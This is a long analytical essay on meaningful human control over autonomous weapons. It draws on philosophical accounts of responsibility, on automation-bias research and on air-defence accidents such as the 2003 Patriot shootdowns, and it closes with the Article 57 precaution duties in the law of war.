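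*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains the two conditions for guidance control. First, the process behind a decision must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a neighbour does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. People make a process their own by understanding that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to use a random method.

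For the officer who launches a fire-and-forget missile, we would ask whether the officer would have held fire if a report had warned of a bus. If so, the decision responded to reasons, and it does not matter that the officer had no options left two hours later. We imagine the report only to test how the officer decides.

Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* extends guidance control to omissions, such as a controller's failure to stop a missile. Suppose the controller sees the early bus, decides to let the missile hit it, and never learns that the data link had just failed. The controller made that decision freely and deserves blame for it, but is much harder to hold responsible for the deaths, because no order would have prevented them.

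Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion and hold that we are responsible only for what we could have avoided, a view known as the "principle of alternative possibilities" (PAP). Even they can accept that the chance to avoid it came earlier. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* describes a driver who cannot avoid a pedestrian who runs into the road, but who could have chosen another route. We would not normally blame the driver for not doing so, since the driver had no reason to expect the pedestrian. An earlier chance to avoid a death therefore establishes blame only if the person also had some reason to take it.

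### Drunk drivers and unforeseeable results

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding someone responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. Dan could not help it at the time, but his responsibility traces back to the drinking, because he could have stayed sober and everybody knows that drinking impairs driving.

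Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many apparent cases of tracing fail because the earlier self could not have known what would follow. One of his examples is Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself rude and inconsiderate because he thinks it will attract girls. Decades later, when he is rude without thinking about it, he cruelly lays off a group of employees. We blame Jeff, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine our idea of what people must know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

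Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to be able to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point. He did not need to foresee the layoffs. They make a similar point about Ruben, who comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his young niece in the air as he usually does, and fails to catch her. Although Ruben could not have known that he would drop her this time, he could have known that he might.

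The commander who authorised the missile strike is in a similar position. Anyone could have foreseen that some civilian vehicle might stop beside the launcher during a flight of almost two hours, even though nobody could have foreseen that a particular bus would do so 25 seconds before impact. On Fischer and Tognazzini's reply, we can therefore trace responsibility for the deaths back to the authorisation.

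This reply needs a limit, because if we describe the outcome broadly enough, every commander can foresee that an attack might kill a civilian. A person can also foresee a risk without being wrong to take it. Ruben had no good reason to risk dropping a child, whereas the commander may have had a good reason to attack a rocket launcher. Tracing identifies the decision an inquiry should examine, but the inquiry must still judge whether that decision was reasonable.

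Another of Vargas's cases is closer to the controller's position. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, sees an alligator approaching her two-year-old son and freezes in terror until it has taken him. Fischer and Tognazzini would excuse her, because she had no control over her paralysis. If she deserves any blame, they say, it is for not finding out about the local wildlife before the trip. By the same reasoning, if a controller froze at the sight of the early bus, an inquiry should ask what training the controller had received and who decided it was sufficient.

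Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks this strategy may deal with Vargas's own examples but does not solve the larger problem. Other critics would do without tracing. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains these cases. On King's approach, Dan is responsible for recklessly getting drunk before driving, and we do not need to extend his responsibility to the moment of the crash. In the missile case, we would judge the commander for taking the risk, whether or not a bus arrived. Both approaches focus on an earlier decision, but only under tracing is the commander responsible for the deaths themselves.

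### The tracking and tracing conditions

Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single decision-making system, and propose two conditions that the system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate a person from the final effect.
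- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who watches Roger Federer win match point in a Wimbledon final and switches off the television. Unknown to the viewer, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer reasonably and correctly believes that Federer has won, but would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Similarly, a controller whose video has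 frozen on an empty road may be right that the road is empty, but would still believe it if a bus arrived.

Good test results do not prove that software is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The program would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

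The missile's software tracks one of the commander's reasons, because the missile would have found nothing to attack if the launcher had driven away and no other launcher was nearby. But the software does not track the commander's reason to spare civilians, because it would do the same with or without a bus. If tracking depended on the software alone, the missile would fail the condition as soon as the bus arrived. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators and their screens as part of the system, so a controller can supply the response that the software lacks.

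Suppose that the engineer warned the commander about the software, and that the commander accepted responsibility for the strike. The two conditions then give these results:

| Case | Does the system respond to the bus? | To whom does the strike trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Early bus, attentive controller | Yes, the controller can divert the missile in time | The commander, and the controller if he or she understands the system and the role |
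| Late bus | No, the bus arrives within the last 30 seconds | The commander |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No, if the bus arrives after launch | The commander, and the officer if he or she understood the missile |

In the late bus example, somebody is answerable for the strike even though the system could not respond to the relevant change. Because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider both conditions necessary, the missile was outside meaningful human control for the last 30 seconds. The commander still had control over whether to take that risk with people on the road.

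Changing the surroundings can also help a system meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, a fire-and-forget missile would not need to respond to buses if troops could close the road for the missile's whole flight. Keeping other traffic away is much harder on a road the enemy holds than on a motorway.

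The tracing condition fails if the necessary understanding is divided among several people. The engineer may know that the software cannot recognise civilians but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander may accept that responsibility but believe that the missile avoids buses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Tracing should also prevent accidents by ensuring that somebody has both the knowledge and the motive to act.

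That duty can begin well before the attack. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check, or have others check, whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if by then there is no way to avoid it. But pilots rely on engineers and inspectors, so the responsibility may lie with them instead. Likewise, the controller would have to ask before the watch begins how long a diversion takes and whether it needs the commander's permission. The designers would have to make the answers easy to find.

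Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control of a weapon from far away and long before an attack. They reject O'Connell and Asaro's claim that control always requires a human decision close to the attack, but they also doubt that following existing targeting procedures is enough, because commanders may not understand a complex weapon or feel responsible for what it does. In 2018 they thought that an autonomous weapon starting attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment would be outside meaningful human control. That judgement depended partly on the machines of the time, and software that could reliably recognise a bus would remove one of their reasons for it.

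### Reasons close to the act and remote from it

The commander wants to destroy the launcher, the controller may want to spare the people near it, and the law forbids some attacks. Philosophers who later applied the tracking condition to self-driving cars ranked such reasons by how closely they influence what a machine does. A driver's intention to turn right is close to the car's behaviour, the plan to get home safely is more remote, and traffic law is more remote still.

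They used the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it responded to his close reasons, but not to his more remote wish to arrive alive. It failed to detect the lorry. It also failed to detect that the driver was in no position to take over, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop. More automation might therefore have given the driver more control, in the sense of making the car do what he wanted overall.

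A missile that could recognise buses and turn away by itself would similarly respond better to the commander's wish to avoid killing civilians, even though no person would make the final decision. The commander may have formed that wish long before the launch, and it remains a reason to spare the people on the road even if information about the road goes out of date during the flight.

These philosophers considered a rule for cars under which the machine follows the closest reason that does not conflict with a more remote one. For the missile, this rule would put the protection of civilians above the commander's plan, and the commander's plan above a controller's sudden impulse. A controller could divert the missile to save the bus, but not out of pity for enemy soldiers whom the commander had decided to attack. Leveringhaus, who wants soldiers to remain free not to shoot, would presumably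 object. A different ordering would give the controller the final say. The scale helps to identify the choice between these orderings, but people still have to make that choice on moral grounds.

### The archer and the self-correcting arrow

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) describes control as varying with skill, time and uncertainty. An expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. A novice who is just as eager to hit the target shoots without considering the wind, and so has less control. Once the arrow is released, neither archer can do anything about a gust. Devitt concludes that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what might happen in the meantime.

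A commander who understands the missile and has studied the traffic is like the expert archer, but even an expert would struggle to predict who will be on a road in two hours.

Devitt then imagines an arrow that can steer itself back to the path its archer chose. In her view, no human controls this arrow in flight, but it is still "operating in abidance with human intent". She compares it to Tomahawks and loitering munitions, which keep to a target a person has selected. An outcome can also match intent by luck, as a gust might carry the novice's arrow into the bullseye, which the novice wanted to hit but could not hit reliably.

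The self-correcting arrow corrects for wind, but not for a change in what the archer would want. If a child ran in front of the target, wind might blow an ordinary arrow clear of the child, while the self-correcting one would hold its course. Devitt considers a similar case in which a child walks into a building after somebody has fired at it. She writes that for most of history people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, if those who fired did the best they could with what they knew. A weapon that could abort by itself might save the child, and she thinks preventing the harm seems just. But she leaves open whether such a weapon would be under meaningful human control.

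On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the ability to abort would count in favour of control because it would make the weapon respond to a relevant human reason, though somebody would still have to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. Anyone who thinks control requires a person to make the decision would say that this falls short, because the weapon only acted as a person wished. The child would be safe either way, so the disagreement matters mainly to those who, like O'Connell, think a person must make the decision to kill.

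### Can there be control if nobody can intervene?

Critics who want a late human decision can object that a weapon might meet both conditions even if no one could stop it. A fire-and-forget missile could meet them if its commander understood it well and used it only where nothing relevant was likely to change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. But they intend their conditions only as necessary ones, so a critic can add a requirement for late intervention without rejecting the rest of the account.

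The tracking condition is also more demanding than this objection suggests. It requires the system to respond to changes in the relevant people's reasons as well as changes in the facts. Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour after launch. A missile that could recognise every bus would still need a communications link to receive word that the commander no longer wanted to attack. In that case, a late order may be the only way for the weapon to keep tracking human reasons.

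### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whether the relevant reasons are those of a commander, a designer or a legislator, so people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues raise the same difficulty and propose that designers specify the morally significant situations in which a system should operate. They also hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A controller who could see the bus but had no authority to divert the missile would therefore bear less responsibility than the commander who withheld that authority.

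Because of this openness, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an indiscriminate weapon as under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, since it tracks the commander's bad reasons. It follows, oddly, that if a missile hits a bus, a commander who did not care about the passengers had more control over it than one who did. The two philosophers can reply that the callous commander kills the passengers deliberately, while the conscientious one kills them by accident, and that control should reflect this difference. They also stress that meaningful human control does not make an attack right. But this version of control is not enough by itself to protect civilians.

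### Thermostats, grenades and bans

Wood objects to the tracking condition itself. He gives the example of a thermostat that keeps his office at 72°F. If a colleague with a medical condition comes to visit, he has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot detect this. Wood argues that even if he can adjust the thermostat only in the early morning and forgets, he still controls it and has neglected his duty to the colleague. He adds that international law has never required weapons to track moral reasons, and that if unexpected changes destroyed control, even a change in the wind would do so.

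Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that Wood is part of the system, so he and the thermostat together track his reasons when he remembers his colleague and adjusts it, but not when he forgets. Wood is right that we would still say he controlled the thermostat, and that his negligence makes him blameworthy. The disagreement is over whether "meaningful" control means control over the device or over what it does to people in changed circumstances. Wood's sense may be enough for deciding whom to blame, but the tracking condition is more useful for deciding whether a missile is safe to use beside a road.

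Wood instead asks whether a machine extends its user's will. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot control every fragment, but knows how grenades behave and accepts some risk of hitting a civilian. Wood says the grenade is under meaningful human control, and so is an autonomous weapon if its user can reasonably foresee its effects and has limited them beforehand. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because users cannot be sure which rules those weapons will follow.

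Wood contrasts this with people who hand their will over to a machine. He thinks an analyst who approves every target but always defers to the software controls nothing, even though the analyst is technically in the loop and may approve the target moments before the strike. A commander who carefully limits a weapon hours beforehand may have much more control. Wood, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, therefore denies that a late human action is enough to establish control.

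Wood also calls some versions of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise". If control requires a person to take part in every attack, no weapon that operates without supervision can qualify. He argues that this reading would also prohibit some missile defences that have been in service for years, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads. But some supporters, such as O'Connell, are open about wanting a ban, and Human Rights Watch has argued that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants. The objection is more effective against governments that endorse a strict definition but expect to keep their missile defences.

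Wood's own standard could also rule out some uses. If a missile cannot recognise civilians and its target is two hours away beside a busy road, the commander who fires it might not be able to foresee its effects well enough to meet the standard.

### What follows for the last point of intervention

None of these accounts makes responsibility depend on being able to stop a weapon at the last moment. A person can be responsible for an attack because of a decision made hours earlier, if they understood the weapon and could foresee the kind of harm that followed. Someone may therefore still be responsible for the passengers' deaths, even though the late bus arrived when no order could divert the missile.

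Under the tracking condition, an early decision gives continuing control only if the system can respond when something important changes. A late chance to intervene is one way to provide that response, and may be the only practical way for a missile that cannot recognise civilians and is approaching a public road. The philosophers do not say how many seconds of unresponsiveness are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that we may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. Thirty seconds might be tolerable on an empty plain but not outside a bus station.

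We also cannot determine from these accounts whether a particular controller would respond as the theory requires. The early bus counts as successful tracking only because we assumed that the controller was watching, would notice the bus within 15 seconds and would be willing to override the machine.

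## Whether people can use a late chance to intervene

In the early bus case, the controller has 45 seconds after the bus stops to notice it, decide that it matters and send the order. Evidence on whether a real controller could do this comes from laboratory experiments, automated cars and above all air defence, where crews have since the 1980s supervised weapons that can fire by themselves.

### Following a machine's wrong advice

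Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. It leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, from 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked participants to monitor simple gauges while doing a second task, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directives. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, although they could have checked other information that contradicted the directives. A year later, Skitka and her colleagues told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better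 overall.

The second result supports the view that accountability belongs at the last chance to intervene, because controllers who expect to explain what they did will probably check the screen more carefully. But the participants could always have found the right answer by checking the screen, and expecting an inquiry cannot help a controller who has no time to do so.

Cummings also suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision, because research on "social loafing" has found that people feel less responsible for a task when they work on it in a group. A second person watching the video might notice the bus sooner, or might assume that the controller has already seen it. Having one person watch the road and the other the data link would reduce that risk.

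Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

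In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These rates are based on all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers used a model to estimate the rates for trials with wrong advice only, which were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

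These rates look far better than Skitka's 39 out of 40 partly because they count trials rather than people who erred. They also don't count a cadet as biased if the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, since that cadet had no answer to switch. The comparison between cadets and the public is more informative. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but cannot prove it.

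Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, a description that made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but it also means that certifying a faulty weapon could make good officers less likely to question it.

MacIntosh worried that a late decision-maker might wrongly call off a sound attack. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this is probably weak evidence of such mistakes. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of it. The count probably includes people who kept an answer that the advice confirmed.

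### Noticing what the machine misses

Because the missile's software gives no warning of the bus, the controller's most likely mistake is an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not test for such errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer.

Long watches make such errors more likely. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist Hawley describes more than 35 years of work on the Patriot, an American air-defence system. When a machine takes over a task, he explains, the people monitoring it are slower to detect problems and respond to them. After Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system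 reliably, but he accepts that they need such systems against large missile attacks.

The controller in the missile strike watches for almost two hours, and nothing happens until the last minute, so noticing the bus may well take longer than the assumed 15 seconds. A fresh controller could take over shortly before impact, but would know less about what was normal on that road.

More reliable automation can make people less likely to catch its errors. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a missile found the right launcher on its first hundred flights, its controllers might watch later flights less closely.

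Drivers of partly automated cars have the same difficulty, even with their own lives at stake. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that trust in such systems can lead drivers to ignore warnings and react more slowly to emergencies. The American road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes in connection with Tesla's Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts, but drivers could ignore the new safety features, and the regulator opened another investigation four months later. These investigations show that a person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road, although they cannot show how often drivers took over successfully.

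Designers can also misjudge how people will respond. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 Max, assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way if it activated by mistake. American investigators reviewed three flights and found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them. Two of the flights crashed, killing 346 people. A military force whose plans allow operators 15 seconds to notice a problem is making the same kind of assumption.

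### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, an operator can also abort the missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they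 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Cummings writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer. That may be true of some engagements, but the British inquiry used witness statements from both countries, so its figure is the better guide to this one. A minute is twice as long as the controller has to decide about the early bus. The inquiry's findings help to explain why the crew still got it wrong:

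- Training: instructors had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had not concentrated on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.
- Software: programmers had based the criteria for a hostile missile on many models from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.
- Communications: the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
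- Identification: nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew also believed that they would be hit if they waited. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The crew were the last people able to prevent the deaths, but they had a good explanation, which implicated the people who had trained them and programmed the computer.

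After this accident, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. According to Hawley, the tactical director in charge there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so taking the launchers off standby caused the first available one to fire. There was no Iraqi missile to hit. The Patriot's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

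An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the Patriot after launch, because it thought the evidence available at the time had been sufficient. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, since they were shooting at what the system had identified as a ballistic missile. The order before launch seems a better reason for criticism, because somebody directing batteries ought to know which mode the batteries are in, though that also depends on whether the Army had trained the director properly.

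The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a more general problem, the small number of missiles relative to friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. Two of the Patriot's 11 actual engagements were mistakes. An operator who accepted every alarm would therefore have been right nine times out of 11, which makes it easier to understand why crews trusted the system.

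The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended that operators be more involved, with new displays and training to support this. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have been enough, because in some of the incidents a person had confirmed a wrongly identified target, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriots to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took them out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

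### Having control and still getting it wrong

In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread a system that was displaying correct information, whereas the Patriot crews had trusted one that was wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the case partly from the Pentagon's investigation. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47. At 10:51 the captain decided to fire, and all 290 people on board died.

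The captain had heard that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Cummings puts much of the blame on the display, which gave the altitude but not how fast it was changing. To work that out, sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator during a battle. The system had also given the airliner a new track number without the captain's knowledge, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier.

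Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and that people had to judge that. Either way, people made the decision and had four minutes to do it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data, concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and held fire. So the right decision was possible in the time available, at least for a crew under less pressure.

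Holding fire can be fatal too. A year earlier, another frigate, USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it. The jet fired two missiles into the ship and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to shoot. A controller 1,600 km from the target is in a much easier position, because wrongly calling off the missile loses a chance to destroy the launcher but does not endanger the controller.

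Similar mistakes still occur. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired at two of the jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

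TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the Navy's inquiry found. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the sailors on duty did not know. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. During the incident, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, presumably made by someone who had realised that something was wrong. The inquiry held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, but concluded that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it.

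### The moral buffer

A controller may see a bus in time to redirect a missile and still let it continue. Cummings argues that an interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that allows people to kill without fully considering the consequences. Physical remoteness and screens that resemble video games both contribute to this distance. People may also feel that the computer is in charge and therefore responsible. Cummings is particularly concerned about missiles that operators can redirect from over 1,000 miles away.

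Cummings's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers have often refused to kill hand to hand but have almost never refused to fire from a distance.

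Neither source tested a weapon's interface. Milgram's participants were obeying a person in the room, and soldiers firing from far away may comply for other reasons, such as seeing no civilians. Cummings presents the moral buffer as a possibility designers should consider, and it remains a plausible hypothesis.

Whether people can use a late chance to intervene also depends on what the screen shows. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol for what was actually a Tornado with two men aboard. The controller in the missile strike has live video of a bus full of passengers and may feel less distant from them than the officer who launched the missile at a set of coordinates. A display that showed the bus only as a dot would remove that advantage. Skitka's second experiment suggests that telling controllers beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions could also help.

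### How long a window people need

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined accidents involving four. They conclude that, besides being able to abort, an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around the target, and be able to question the machine's choice. They think air-defence crews often cannot meet these requirements and are unintentionally "set up to fail". Because Bode and Watts selected accidents, their cases cannot show how often crews intervene successfully, but they show that giving crews more time may help little.

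In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range air-defence system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran after mistaking it for a cruise missile. They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. According to the Iranian Revolutionary Guards, the operator tried to get authorisation, could not get through, and fired. Crews have made fatal mistakes with ten seconds, one minute and four minutes to decide. In the two longer cases, more time would have helped mainly if the crew had also had better information or a habit of doubting the first report.

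The West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice after looking at a picture for 7 or 10 seconds, but they were expecting a question and knew which features to check. This suggests that around ten seconds might be enough for a controller who is already watching the right place, has a simple rule for when to abort, and needs nobody's permission. It is unlikely to be enough for consulting a superior or working out whether a strange reading is a fault. A force should plan on at least a minute for those tasks and give the controller a second source of information, such as a camera. These figures are judgements based on a handful of cases, not measured thresholds. One proposed rule sets a five-second minimum, which would exclude the shortest windows but still allow some that are too short to use.

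By this standard, the controller can probably use the 30 seconds in the early bus case if they have standing orders to divert the missile from any civilian vehicle, but not if they must first consult the commander.

The usable window also leaves out the chance that somebody fails at one of the steps. A rough way to include it is:

*Chance of stopping the strike = chance of noticing in time × chance of judging correctly × chance of having permission in time × chance that the order takes effect*

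Each of these probabilities assumes that the previous steps succeeded. With invented values of 80, 90, 90 and 95 per cent, the chance that every step succeeds is about 62 per cent. The passengers would die in more than a third of such cases, even though each step is fairly reliable.

None of these studies measured those chances for a trained weapon operator who can abort an attack already under way. The cadets judged pictures of aircraft, and the air-defence crews mostly had to decide whether to fire. To fill this gap, researchers could put working missile controllers through simulated flights of realistic length, most of them uneventful. On a few flights, a bus would stop beside the target at a random time before impact. On others, a military lorry would stop there instead, so that researchers could count mistaken aborts as well as missed ones. They could also vary whether controllers needed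 permission to abort, how many screens they had to watch, and whether they expected to have to justify their decisions. A commander planning a strike beside a road could then use a measured figure instead of the assumed 15 seconds, and would know how often controllers take longer.

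## Whether the law of war requires an attack to stay cancellable

A controller who sees the early bus may have a legal duty to divert the missile as well as a moral one. The legal duty comes mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers broadly agree that anyone who learns that a strike would be unlawful, and can still stop it, must do so. They disagree about whether an attacker must also ensure that someone will be able to stop it.

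### What Article 57 requires

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, goes through the article's duties one by one. These matter most for timing:

| Duty | Who bears it | In the missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Everyone conducting military operations | The staff at headquarters and on the ship |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Checking that the launcher is real and still there |
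| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Choosing the missile and the time of the strike |
| Refrain from launching if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Weighing the launcher against the likely deaths |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | The text names nobody | Diverting the missile, or making it circle |

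The negotiators disagreed about whom the phrase "plans or decides" should cover. The Swiss delegation feared that it would burden junior officers with duties that belonged to the high command, but most delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide what happens to civilians. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses this history to argue that the duties reach everyone from the soldier who fires to the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, and even those who develop and approve it. Including developers seems too broad, because the engineer in the missile strike wrote software years earlier and did not plan or decide on the attack.

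The duty of constant care is the broadest because it covers troop movements and other operations as well as attacks. Quéguiner argues that it has legal force of its own and is not just a preamble to the other duties. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, interprets "constant" as requiring people to stay aware of the situation throughout an operation, not just while preparing it. If the same applies to missiles, headquarters must stay aware of the situation after the missile has left the ship.

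According to Quéguiner, the duty to cancel falls above all on the people carrying out the attack, because they may learn things that the planners did not know. If an aircrew find a red cross on a building they have orders to bomb, they must stop, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. The duty can apply even after the weapon's release. NATO described such a case in April 1999, during its bombing of Yugoslavia. A pilot attacking a radar launched a weapon, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

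Some lawyers would excuse soldiers in a large coordinated attack from the duty to cancel or suspend it, since a tank driver cannot judge the military advantage of the whole operation. Quéguiner replies that a driver who sees civilians sheltering under the target must at least pause and ask. The controller therefore still has a duty, even though he or she needs the commander's permission. If the missile can circle, the controller can suspend the attack while contacting the commander, but if it cannot, waiting for an answer may mean letting the strike go ahead.

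The launcher is still a military target with the bus nearby, so the duty to cancel applies only if the passengers' deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying it. Killing a busload of people to destroy one launcher would probably be excessive, unless perhaps the launcher was about to fire on a town. Even if the strike was lawful, the duty of constant care would be a reason to let the missile circle until the bus left, if the launcher was likely to stay put.

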